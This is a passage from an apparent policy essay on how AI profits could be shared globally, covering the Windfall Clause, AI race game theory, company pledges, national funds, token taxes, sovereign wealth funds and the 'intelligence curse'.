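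Fourteen regimes are too few to separate the effects of five causes, and some of the regimes are closely related. The ISA's mining regime and Article 82 come from one treaty, and the same two countries negotiated over the Timor Sea and Greater Sunrise. The causes also affect each other. The United States' refusal to join the treaty made rights to the nodules less secure, which made mining riskier and so less profitable. ISA members then had less reason to finish their rules.

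Results alone are also weak evidence of why states chose a design. *Rational design in motion* (Thompson, 2010) argues that researchers who explain institutions from their final form should also study the decisions and bargaining behind them. An equal split, for example, could reflect equal bargaining power, or negotiators could have chosen it because it was the easiest number to agree on.

Norway's regime attracts attention because it succeeded and Chad's because it failed so badly, while ordinary arrangements that pay out every year get much less. Fishing licences rarely appear in debates about benefit sharing, yet the Marshall Islands earns more from foreign tuna fleets each year than the ISA, Article 82 and the Cali Fund together have ever paid out.

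## Design proposals for sharing AI returns

Foreign fleets pay the Marshall Islands because they need its permission to fish. A poor country has nothing similar to withhold from an AI company. Proposals for sharing AI returns therefore rely on companies' promises, their home governments, or taxes a country can charge its own users.

### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies sign a contract to donate part of any enormous future profits. They would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of earning that much. The contract works like an income tax with brackets that depend on world output. The table breaks down one year's payment for a company that earns $5 trillion in profit when world output is $268 trillion, an OECD estimate for 2060 in 2010 dollars.

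| Profit as a share of world output | Rate owed | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268bn | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412bn | $24.12bn |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320bn | $464bn |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | 9.8% on average | $5,000bn | $488.12bn |

That would be about $49 for each of the roughly 10 billion people likely to be alive in 2060.

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues thought no company earned enough to owe anything under the Windfall Clause. NVIDIA would owe money now if it had signed. At the rate of its latest quarter, it earns about $310 billion a year. If world output is $120 trillion, NVIDIA would owe nothing on the first $120 billion and 1 percent of the other $190 billion, or $1.9 billion. The clause would raise large sums only once a company earned more than $1.2 trillion a year.

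The high threshold makes the promise cheap to sign. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in an earlier paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, imagined a company with a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. Discounting at 10 percent a year, they put the cost of signing at $649 million. Their assumptions actually give about $1 billion, which is still small for a company that might earn trillions. If the company had an even chance of owing the same annual sum starting in ten years, signing would cost it about $1 trillion.

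This also affects whether directors may sign, because American company law requires them to act in the company's interest. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005 that eventually earned him $5.3 billion, though investors had valued the company at only $100 million earlier that year. The argument was stronger in 2020 than it is now for a company valued at nearly $1 trillion, because investors already expect huge profits, which raises the promise's expected cost.

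The clause could pay people abroad, which O'Keefe and colleagues see as a primary advantage over a tax, because a tax would mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collected it. They leave open whether the money should go equally to states, equally to people, or first to the poorest.

### When companies would gain by signing

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses game theory to examine when self-interest would lead companies to sign such a clause. In the model, companies race to build an AI system that transforms the economy. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Because taking care slows a company down, the one with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. Winning safely is worth 1 to a company, while a rival's safe win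 is worth 1 − e, where e measures how much the company minds losing.

If the companies know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ / e, capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of 0.2 and e at 0.5, s is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. A windfall clause narrows the gap between winning and losing because both the winner and the losers value the donated money, so the leader can be more careful. The table assumes companies value a donated dollar at 70 percent of one they keep.

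| | No clause | Winner donates 68% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 40% | About 100% |
| Value to the winner | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Value to a loser | 0.20 | 0.64 |

Even the company that gives away two-thirds of its prize is better off. Companies also often gain from signing before they know who is ahead. In the main two-company example, they gain from pledging the entire prize if they value donated money at least 60 percent as much as their own. They gain more when the race is more dangerous.

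Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company can benefit from a safer race without signing. But this gives each company a veto, and the competitors include Chinese and American companies whose governments are rivals.

The result also depends on companies believing that they can't earn a windfall without risking disaster. If the leading company expects to win safely, signing only costs it money. Companies gain most when they like the causes that receive the donations, which is a reason to let them choose. The model works equally well whether the money goes to other countries or all stays in California.

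### Making the winner pay

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike doubts that anyone could enforce such a promise. In a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he imagines a company with $11 trillion in annual profit and says it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers in one year to get out of it. If the people who wrote the contract had spent $10 million on it, the company could outspend them a million to one. Leike knew of no court case where one side had outspent the other by much more than a thousand to one.

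His numbers are deliberately invented, and the first is too high. Under the bracket schedule, a company with that profit would owe about $1.7 trillion if world output were $268 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. Each extra lawyer also helps less after the first few hundred. But even a much smaller imbalance would be a serious problem, particularly if the company could influence lawmakers as well as judges.

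To counter the simpler tricks, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the contract could cover all of a company's subsidiaries and count the price of any AI system it sold as profit. They concede that a company this powerful might also bribe or threaten officials. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, argues that if a company simply broke the contract, the other party might not receive adequate damages. A term written to fix this might fail because courts could treat it as a penalty.

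Investors could also prefer companies that hadn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company could donate shares instead of cash, then raise money by selling new shares with a stronger claim on the windfall. This might satisfy investors, but they would be paid before the public.

Another objection is that the clause could make the AI race worse. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, assumes that managers would decide who gets the donations. A chief executive who owns a tenth of a company would normally receive a tenth of its profit. If the company had to donate half its profit, the chief executive's share would fall to a twentieth of the total, but they would also control the donated half. Someone with strong political views might value that more, and rivals with different views would be more afraid of losing.

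Bova and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they assume losers get some value from the winner's donations. Which conclusion is right depends mostly on who controls the money. Larks would name the beneficiaries in advance, with an equal cash payment to everyone in the world as one option. In the distribution plans O'Keefe and colleagues sketched, the money also goes to a separate body, though they suggest companies would be more willing to sign if they had some influence over how it is spent.

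### What companies have done instead

No AI company appears to have adopted the Windfall Clause. OpenAI came closest, capping its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigning anything above that to a nonprofit. In early 2025, Dennis, Manning and colleagues found no other company in the AI supply chain that had to distribute profits above a set level (*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*). OpenAI removed the cap in a restructuring that it completed in late October 2025, a date given by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning to hold the company to its mission.

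The OpenAI Foundation can receive money from OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters*, the foundation's first commitment is $25 billion for health programmes, disease research and protection against AI risks. Disease research can help people everywhere, but it doesn't give any country a share of OpenAI's profits.

In October 2026, Anthropic said it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund if stockholders approved. *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) puts the stake at $48 billion, or about $6 for each person in the world. *Anthropic commits 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* (Liu, 2026) reports that the board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above an undisclosed baseline. If the value doubled from the baseline, the fund could own 9 percent,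 but the board could also add nothing.

Anthropic's fund would have money to spend long before Anthropic's profits reached 1 percent of world output. But the fund would be a company owned by Anthropic, so outsiders could not demand a share. Anthropic has said it might give to nonprofits or directly to "specific populations". Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that it shared few details about which groups or issues it would support. The fund could therefore pay people in Malawi or spend everything on retraining American workers.

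Elon Musk promised a share of his company SpaceX, which also develops AI, to "every kid in America", according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). His promise did not cover children in other countries.

### National funds

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund to give citizens a stake in growth from AI. It has also reportedly considered giving the US government 5 percent of the company. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth about $43 billion, or $125 for each American.

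Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger plan, under which large AI companies would give half their stock to a national fund. His office expects the fund to hold $7 trillion. If it spent 3 percent of its value a year, as Norway's guideline allows, it could distribute $210 billion annually, which is about $610 for each American or $26 for each person in the world. Congress has not passed his bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

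President Donald Trump also spoke about a national fund in June 2026, but Congress would have to approve the spending before the government could pay dividends from one.

Neither OpenAI's proposal nor the Sanders bill gives people abroad a share. The Sanders bill would even take wealth from some of them, because foreigners own part of the American stock market. Norway's oil fund, for example, invests in large AI companies, so Norwegians would lose half of those holdings to Americans.

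A national fund could still pay people abroad if lawmakers wanted it to. A tenth of the $210 billion would provide $30 a year for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. But American voters would have to accept a dividend about $61 smaller, and they could vote to end the payments at any election.

### Taxing AI where people use it

A country with no AI companies of its own can still tax what its residents buy from foreign ones. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, which the developer would pay to the government of the country where the user is. At a rate of 10 percent, a developer would owe 10 cents for every $1 it bills a user. Like Korinek and Lockwood, they would tax only final consumers, so that businesses could use AI as an input without paying the tax. Small AI companies would be exempt.

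Moving servers to a tax haven would not help the developer, because the tax depends on where the user is. A country also does not need a treaty to levy the tax, so Chad, for example, could in principle start next year.

Irwin and colleagues worry that developers would misreport usage to reduce their tax. Developers can split the same text into tokens in different ways, secretly run a cheaper model in place of the expensive one they claim to provide, or leave out the hidden tokens a model produces while reasoning. They would have cloud companies check the numbers in three stages:

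1. The cloud company compares the developer's report with its own records, without seeing inside the model.
2. If that fails, the government charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway's rule on oil prices works in a similar way.
3. As a last resort, auditors examine the model and how it produced its answers.

Researchers have not yet solved the technical problems of the first two stages, so for now a government would need the third. Developers are likely to resist it to protect trade secrets.

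A simpler tax, set as a percentage of the bill, might avoid most of these problems because officials would need to know how much the user paid, not how many tokens the model produced. Many countries already use sales records to charge value added tax on digital services that foreign companies sell to consumers. Counting tokens matters much more if the tax is a fixed amount per token, or if the government wants to tax free services.

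The larger problem for a poor country is that it has little to tax. Suppose 1 percent of Chad's roughly 20 million people paid $20 a month for an AI subscription. They would spend $48 million a year, and a 10 percent tax would raise $4.8 million, or 24 cents per Chadian. That is more than seabed mining is likely to pay. But even 1 percent may be optimistic, because in January 2025 a year of ChatGPT Plus cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries.

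Some of the tax would also come from Chadians, not the developer. The developer would bear the tax itself if it kept the same price worldwide, but if it raised its price in Chad by 10 percent, its users there would pay, and the tax would move money within Chad without bringing in any from abroad. Google and Amazon passed on part of Britain's digital services tax in this way.

Companies that run open-weight models on their own computers would escape the tax, since nobody bills them for tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips to find them, but this would need the cooperation that a national tax was meant to avoid. They also expect the United States to threaten countries that adopt the tax, as it did over digital services taxes. They propose that many countries act together, backed by a market as large as the EU's. This would probably work better for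 Kenya than acting alone, though it would involve much of the difficulty of negotiating a treaty.

### Resources, access and money

Dennis and colleagues compare three ways to share AI's benefits with other countries.

| What countries receive | Examples | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for developing AI | Computing power, data, training for engineers | Countries can build systems for their own needs | One resource is of little use without the others |
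| Access to finished systems | Subsidies, lower prices, open-weight models | Countries avoid the cost of developing AI | People need electricity, internet access and skills |
| Money | Company donations, foreign aid, a global fund that owns shares | Recipients can buy what they need most | Companies and taxpayers have to give it up |

They also describe five challenges. The first is that sharing may be unnecessary if prices fall quickly and AI spreads by itself. For simple uses, the evidence supports this fairly well. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 models by early 2025, and the price per token was falling. But cheaper tokens don't help people without an internet connection, and about a third of the world's population lacked reliable access.

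Sharing may also be politically impossible. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid, despite having had decades to reach it. Sharing might also make the world more dangerous, by helping criminals or hostile governments obtain powerful systems, or by adding competitors to a race in which developers already have reasons to neglect safety. Sharing money carries less of this risk because most recipients would spend it on things other than AI.

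The last two challenges come from the countries that lead in AI. They may refuse to share technology they consider important for their security, as the United States already does with advanced chips. Or they may share it and then use it to pressure the countries that depend on it. Access is especially useful for this because a provider can withdraw it overnight.

Governments are least willing to share money, although it is the safest thing to share. Access to AI is easier to obtain because the provider can gain from it. The Export-Import Bank of the United States helps foreign buyers pay for American AI, though it approved less than $8 million of this financing between January 2020 and September 2023.

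### The UN's plans and the moral case

In September 2024, UN members asked for voluntary ways to finance AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries. Secretary-General António Guterres has since called for a global AI fund to pay for training, data and affordable computing power, and in February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion. Companies could easily afford this, since it is about 4 percent of NVIDIA's operating profit in a single quarter. But companies could also afford the contributions requested for the Cali Fund, and hardly any of them paid.

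Even if donors supplied the full $3 billion, the fund would help countries use AI rather than share AI profits the way an oil treaty shares revenue. The total would not rise if AI profits did.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that people everywhere are entitled to something more. Both philosophers work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. They offer five arguments for a universal claim to benefit materially from advanced technology:

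- People have human rights to essential goods, and technology is often the best way to provide them.
- Withholding a cheap and useful technology wastes lives and talent.
- It is unfair that people's prospects depend so much on where they were born.
- Inventors build on knowledge from all over the world and owe something back.
- Global economic rules harm many poor people, and technology can help to repair that.

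Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that some of these arguments do not cover everyone. The first no longer applies once people's basic needs are met, and a child on a remote island may have contributed nothing to AI. They think that together the arguments succeed where each alone falls short. The combined arguments plausibly show that everyone should get something, but they don't settle how much. It could be anything from a free chatbot to a large yearly dividend.

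They deliberately leave the method open. Free access, subsidies, redistribution of profits and even ordinary sales could satisfy the claim, as long as the price does not exclude too many people. They deny that inventors have a moral right to keep all the benefits. Few AI companies claim such a right, so most could accept the conclusion without changing much.

### Access in place of cash

The best reason to share access to AI is that it can cost the giver much less than it is worth to the recipient. Suppose a developer sells a subscription for $240 a year that costs $60 to run. A nurse in Malawi can't afford it, so the developer loses no sale by giving her one. If the subscription is worth $150 a year to her, because it helps her treat patients or earn extra money, the gift does two and a half times as much for her as $60 in cash. Giving away oil has no similar advantage, because the producer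 could have sold each barrel.

Access is also harder to steal. An official can divert money paid to the treasury but would gain little from diverting a million people's chatbot accounts. Developers also have a commercial reason to offer access, because users who start with a free account may pay when their incomes rise.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that foreign aid often comes with conditions and distortions, whereas mobile phones improved incomes, schooling and health in poor countries without either. But they compare phones with aid in general, and cash paid directly to people in Kenya also worked well.

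If the nurse has no reliable electricity, the subscription may be worth only $20 to her, and she would be better off with the $60. Cash can also buy things AI can't provide, such as food or housing. The case for access is therefore strongest where people already have phones and electricity, and where the service would cost much less to provide than to buy. It could become much stronger if AI systems learn to do the work of the doctors and engineers that poor countries lack.

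### Ownership before the profits arrive

Predistribution means changing who owns assets before they produce profits, so that more people receive those profits directly. For AI, this would mean giving people or countries shares in AI companies early instead of taxing the profits later.

A stake in an AI company can cost far less if a country buys it early. When investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, a 1 percent stake would have cost about $1.6 billion. At the March 2026 valuation, it would have been worth $8.5 billion, less any dilution from new shares. A country that spent those 17 months waiting for a tax treaty would have received nothing.

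A shareholder also has a stronger position than an aid recipient. A parliament can quickly cut an aid budget, but a company that pays a dividend must pay the same amount on every share of the same class. If AI profits grow 17 times larger than expected, as Chad's oil revenue did, shareholders' income can grow with them without a new negotiation.

Shares can also serve as insurance. The Philippines, where call centres employ more than a million people, could lose many of those jobs to AI. If it owned part of the companies whose systems replaced these workers, it would have more money just when it needed to support the unemployed. Dennis and colleagues describe an international version, in which a public body buys shares in companies across the AI supply chain and pays the dividends to people in many countries.

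Buying shares now would achieve less than it would have a few years ago, because the market price already includes the large profits that investors expect. To share the rent, a fund needs free or discounted shares, so a company has to provide them voluntarily or a government has to require it to. Anthropic's 5 percent would qualify if some of it went to people abroad. Poor countries could buy stakes in younger companies while prices are low, but most of those companies will fail.

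O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that companies defend themselves against large outside shareholders, often by issuing discounted new shares to all other shareholders once a buyer owns 10 or 15 percent of the company. Non-voting shares would worry managers less, although their owners would have no say in how the companies used AI.

Foreign owners would depend on American law as well. In 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held there, and it could do the same to a country's AI shares. The United States would find it more awkward to freeze the shares of a fund owned jointly by a hundred countries.

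## Testing which features would carry over to AI

Most countries currently have no recognised claim to AI revenue. If a hundred countries jointly owned AI shares, they would at least have legal title to an asset.

### Public title

Norway charges oil companies partly as the owner of the oil, and São Tomé could ask for 40 percent of a disputed zone because it had a claim to the seabed. No law gives a state, or humankind, a similar claim to an AI model. The developer owns it, and arguments for sharing AI wealth that rest on training data or shared knowledge are arguments for changing the law.

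Governments can create legal title to a resource that nobody owns. States did this with radio frequencies by requiring licences, and the United States has since raised more than $200 billion by auctioning them. Coastal states claimed the seabed out to 200 nautical miles in much the same way. In both cases, the state could stop people from using the resource without permission. The United States could also require a licence to train frontier models and charge for it, but the same law would raise nothing in Chad because nobody trains frontier models there.

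A government doesn't need title to something to tax it. Britain, for example, taxes search engines it doesn't own. Title matters more when a country wants a share of another country's tax revenue, because without it the country is asking for a voluntary transfer, which the other country can stop.

### What can move and what can't

An oil company can't move an oil deposit abroad when taxes rise. Some parts of the AI industry can move almost immediately, while others would need years.

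| Part of the industry | Where most of it is | How easily it can leave | Who could tax it without American or Chinese consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and patents | United States and China | On paper, in a day | Hardly anyone |
| Data centres | United States and China | The buildings stay, but the owner can move the chips or not replace them | Other host countries, lightly |
| Advanced chip factories and equipment makers | Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands | Only over many years | The governments there |
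| Customers | Almost everywhere | They stay where they live | Any country, on its own sales |

Irwin and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as American-owned, and DeepSeek and Alibaba as Chinese. Computing power is almost as concentrated in these two countries. In early 2025, by Epoch AI's count, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China had about 15 percent. Multinational companies avoid tax by transferring digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries, so a developer could assign a model to a subsidiary in Bermuda without moving any engineers.

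Taiwan could raise taxes on its chip factories without US approval. But it would have no obligation to share the money, and it is already rich.

Cheap electricity creates a real resource rent within the AI industry. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. If power in Paraguay, which has a large hydropower surplus, cost 2 cents less per kilowatt-hour than at the next-best site, the owner would save $175 million a year. Paraguay could tax nearly all of that saving, or about $25 per Paraguayan a year, before the owner preferred to build elsewhere. This assumes that the sites are otherwise equal and that the United States allows chip exports to Paraguay. Most poor countries have no surplus power.

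Customers are the closest match to an oil deposit because they stay in the country whatever the tax rate, but customers in poor countries spend little on AI.

### Counting, collecting and dividing

An official can measure a barrel of oil and check its price against the world market. Tokens have no standard size, and the number in a given text varies by language and model. If a sentence takes 20 tokens in English and 60 in Amharic, a fixed tax per token costs an Ethiopian user three times as much for the same sentence. Irwin and colleagues would set different rates to correct for this. Taxing a percentage of the bill is simpler, but it has the same bias wherever developers charge by the token.

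Chips are much more like barrels of oil, because an official can count them and look up what the buyer paid. A charge on them would also fall where the rent is easiest to find. But one American company, NVIDIA, sells most of them, and a Taiwanese company makes its chips. An importing country could charge a duty instead, but that would make chips more expensive in the places that have the fewest.

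The Adaptation Fund collected its 2 percent automatically because a UN board issued every carbon credit. AI services have no central issuer, but a few companies handle many of the payments. Three American companies run the marketplaces that bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, and they could easily withhold a levy if the US government let them. Countries that buy AI services can collect a levy through their own banks. Argentina already has card issuers collect value added tax on foreign digital services. This works for a $20 subscription but less well for a multinational company that can sign its AI contract in another country.

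The formula that performed best in the ISA's study would work for AI money without changes, because it uses only population and income. It would also provide some insurance. If AI wiped out a country's call-centre jobs and halved its income per person, its share would rise by about 41 percent. Governments would find it harder to agree on the total to divide. Microsoft, for instance, sells AI inside its office software, and governments would have to decide how much of that revenue counts as AI revenue.

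### Saving when nothing runs out

Norway saves its oil revenue because it can sell each barrel only once. AI doesn't run out, so a country can spend its AI revenue today without leaving less AI for later. If AI makes the world steadily richer, saving could even mean taking from poorer people today to give to richer people in the future. With growth of 3 percent a year, incomes would be 2.4 times as high in 30 years.

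Saving still makes sense because competition might destroy the rent within a few years and revenue could be very uneven. OpenAI's sales grew 50 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, but Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts its annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. A fund that paid out an average over several years, as Alaska's does, would protect recipients from such swings.

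A separate fund with a spending rule could carry over to AI because it depends on political support rather than on oil. But copying Norway's fund too literally would be a mistake. Norway's fund makes the country less dependent on oil, whereas a fund that kept all its AI shares would stay dependent on AI. To follow Norway's example, it would have to sell those shares gradually and buy assets outside AI.

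Even that would give only partial protection. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, warned the finance ministry in a 2026 letter, *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index*, that expected gains from AI also support the share prices of companies outside the technology sector.

### What other countries could withhold

The joint oil zones paid both sides because each could stop the other from drilling. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have comparable leverage because each could seriously slow frontier AI. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, and South Korea makes most of the fast memory that goes with them.

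None of them has used this power to demand a share of AI revenue. The Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China, but largely at American request. Confronting the United States would be dangerous for these countries, because ASML's machines contain American parts and Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for defence. Their companies also earn a lot from AI already, so they have little reason to do so on behalf of Malawi.

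Restricting mineral exports can give a country strong bargaining power, but usually not the countries that need it to gain a share of AI wealth. In October 2025, China announced strict controls on rare earth exports, and within weeks it had negotiated a trade truce with the United States. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines around 70 percent of the world's cobalt, stopped exports in February 2025 and later set quotas. The price of cobalt more than doubled within the year. But cobalt is used mainly in batteries, and AI developers could manage with much less of it.

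Copper is more useful to data centres, and its exporters have tried acting together. Chile, Peru, Zambia and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) formed a cartel in 1967 and agreed to cut exports in 1974. The price stayed low because demand was weak, other countries kept selling and the members struggled to keep to the cuts.

Countries have used their energy to gain access to AI, but not a share of its profits. In 2025, the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States on a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and promised in return to finance American data centres at least as large. Data gives countries even less bargaining power, since developers have already copied most of the public internet. A country could withhold new medical records or recordings of a rare language, but few models would be much worse without them.

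Almost every country can threaten to close its market to an AI developer, but the most it can gain by doing so is the profit the developer makes there. If a developer earns $5 million a year in Chad, it will leave rather than pay $6 million. The European Union could ask for far more, but its members have to agree unanimously on taxes. It proposed a 3 percent digital tax in 2018 and dropped it a year later, after opposition from Ireland, Sweden and Denmark.

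Leading AI states also want help from other countries. Dennis and colleagues note that partnerships could help these states enforce export controls, protect data and intellectual property, and spread safety standards. If smugglers send chips through Malaysia, for example, the United States needs Malaysian customs officers to intercept them. That gives Malaysia something to trade, probably for chips or investment.

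These separate bargains make joint action difficult. The United States can offer each member of a coalition more than that member would get by holding out, and the members with the most to withhold would receive the best offers. A coalition of Europe, Japan and India might well succeed in taxing AI sales, but it would not need Chad's help and would have no commercial reason to share the proceeds with Chad.

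### A 1 percent levy and a 10 percent stake

Suppose AI companies together earned $1 trillion a year and paid a 1 percent levy. The levy would raise $10 billion, or about $1.20 for each person on Earth. If it all went to the 700 million poorest people, each would receive about $14.

Rich countries gave about $212 billion in official aid in 2024, so the levy would add less than 5 percent. Aid has fallen since then. The OECD expected a drop of 9 to 17 percent in 2025, or $19 billion to $36 billion, and the levy would replace only part of that loss.

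The $1 trillion is also a long way off if it counts only model developers' sales. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion works out to $68 billion a year, and OpenAI's $50 billion brings the total to $118 billion. Adding chip and cloud sales would bring the total much closer to $1 trillion but would count some money two or three times, because developers pay cloud companies, which buy chips.

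If the United States and China refused to take part, other countries could tax their own purchases. If they bought 40 percent of the $1 trillion, they would need a 2.5 percent tax to raise the same $10 billion, and the rich countries among them would collect most of it.

The value of a 10 percent stake in the companies depends instead on expected profit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. OpenAI's valuation was still $852 billion when it bought back employees' shares this year, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元！潜在IPO前夕再获强劲增长动能* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. NVIDIA was worth about $4.8 trillion at the end of June. The table assumes a world population of 8.3 billion and a global fund that receives the shares free and spends 3 percent of their value each year, as Norway's guideline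 allows.

| Source of money | Amount per year | For each person on Earth | For each of the 700 million poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% levy on $1 trillion | $10bn | $1.20 | $14 |
| 1% levy on OpenAI and Anthropic now | $1.2bn | $0.14 | $1.70 |
| 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $7.1bn | $0.85 | $10 |
| 10% of OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA | $21.6bn | $2.60 | $31 |
| Official aid in 2024 | $212bn | $26 | $303 |

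The stake in the two developers would pay six times as much as a levy on them, because investors expect their profits to grow enormously. If profits don't grow that much, the shares will fall and the fund will have less to spend. The levy would raise money even from companies that make a loss, but could deepen their losses.

Once the industry matures, how a stake compares with a levy on revenue depends on the profit margin. A stake that earns 10 percent of profit raises as much as a 1 percent levy when the profit margin is 10 percent, and four times as much when the margin is 40 percent.

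The difficulty is obtaining the shares, because their present owners would have to give them up. A tenth of the three companies is worth about $720 billion, more than three years of official aid.

### Norway's AI shares

Buying shares at the market price captures little or no rent, but it needs no treaty, and Norway has done it on a large scale. On 30 June 2026, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs the country's oil fund, held shares worth NOK 612 billion in NVIDIA, NOK 499 billion in Google's owner Alphabet, NOK 347 billion in Microsoft, NOK 232 billion in the chip designer Broadcom and NOK 175 billion in ASML. The Standard's *Norway wealth fund posts record US184b profit in H1* also reports a $34 billion holding in TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker.

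Together with Amazon, Meta, Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and AMD, these holdings were worth about NOK 3,360 billion, or 15 percent of the fund, which is roughly $60,000 for each Norwegian. Paying out 3 percent a year would give each of them $1,800, compared with $1.20 from the global levy. Some of the value comes from other businesses, such as advertising and phones, but the gap is still very large.

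Technology companies of all kinds made up 32.2 percent of the fund's share holdings, according to NBIM's *The investments* (2026). This exposure grew because the fund mostly buys every large listed company in proportion to its size, not because it singled out AI. The fund is not allowed to invest in private equity, as Fortune (2026) notes, so it could not buy Anthropic shares when they were cheap.

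*Stress testing*, by the fund's manager NBIM, estimates what would happen if AI spending failed to make the economy more productive. The fund's shares would fall by 53 percent and its bonds would gain 10 percent. The whole fund would lose 35 percent of its value, or NOK 7,439 billion. A milder version a year earlier produced a fall of 18 percent. A 53 percent fall would also cut the payout from the imagined 10 percent stake in OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA to about $10 billion a year, no more than the levy.

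In August, the fund's chief executive described a worse case, a crash like that of 1929, in which shares lost 80 percent of their value (Tangen 2026, *The Finance Speech*). The fund would fall below NOK 10,000 billion, and the amount the government could spend each year would halve, to about NOK 290 billion. He thinks a full depression is less likely now because central banks have better tools. He also credits the fund's high share returns "largely" to luck.

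Norway can do little to protect itself. In DW's *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble* (2026), the finance professor Karin Thorburn says the fund's managers have almost no room to depart from the market index or hedge. Norges Bank advises against limits on single companies or sectors, partly because past limits would have reduced returns. Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026) reported in November that the fund had lost 8 percent in just over four months, mainly because of American companies. Up to September, however, a stronger krone accounted for NOK 472 billion of the NOK 670 billion lost, according to EconoTimes' *Norway’s Sovereign Wealth Fund Posts Negative 0.5% Q3 Return* (2026).

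Poor countries can't easily copy this, mainly because they have no spare money to invest. Norway has paid NOK 6,285 billion into its fund since 1996, or more than $110,000 per Norwegian at the June exchange rate. To give each person $14 a year at a 3 percent payout, a country needs $467 per person. In Malawi, that is two-thirds of a year's output per person. Borrowing to invest would probably lose money. If Malawi paid 10 percent interest and the shares returned 7 percent, it would lose $3 a year on every $100 borrowed. It could also do more good by spending the money on clinics and roads.

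A fall of 35 percent would also be much harder on such a country. Norway could raise taxes or borrow cheaply while it waited for the market to recover, but Malawi might have to sell its shares when prices were lowest. One consolation is that AI shares would probably fall most if AI proved less profitable than investors had hoped, in which case there would be less AI wealth to miss out on.

Owning part of a company also does not guarantee an equal share of control. The newsletter Universal Asset Owners (2026) calculates that Norway owns 1.17 percent of Alphabet but has only 0.52 percent of the votes. Foreign governments can interfere too. Norges Bank cites an expert council's warning that, in the most extreme case, other states could confiscate the Norwegian fund's assets. Poorer countries have more reason to worry about this than Norway, which is a close American ally.

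### The intelligence curse

Even countries with plenty of AI income may not use it well. In The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that a state living on such income could lose its reasons to look after its people. Governments build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax and because citizens can vote them out or rebel. If AI did most of the work, governments would tax AI companies instead of wages, and schools would no longer bring in enough tax to cover their cost.

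Drago and Laine expect this to be worse than the resource curse. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, but AI and robots could replace many of them. Oil will also run out, which is one reason Saudi Arabia is building up other industries, whereas a government that relied on AI would face no such deadline. In 2022, company taxes supplied only 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country. If that share rose towards the share that oil supplies in oil states, about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, Drago and Laine would see it as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

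Norway is the obvious counterexample. Drago and Laine accept it, citing Masi and Ricciuti's (2019) finding that countries with strong democracies avoided the political harm that usually followed oil discoveries, but they reply that few countries have such institutions. That is true, but the United States, which has the most AI companies, is a long-established democracy, so the exception could cover one of the most important cases, though not China.

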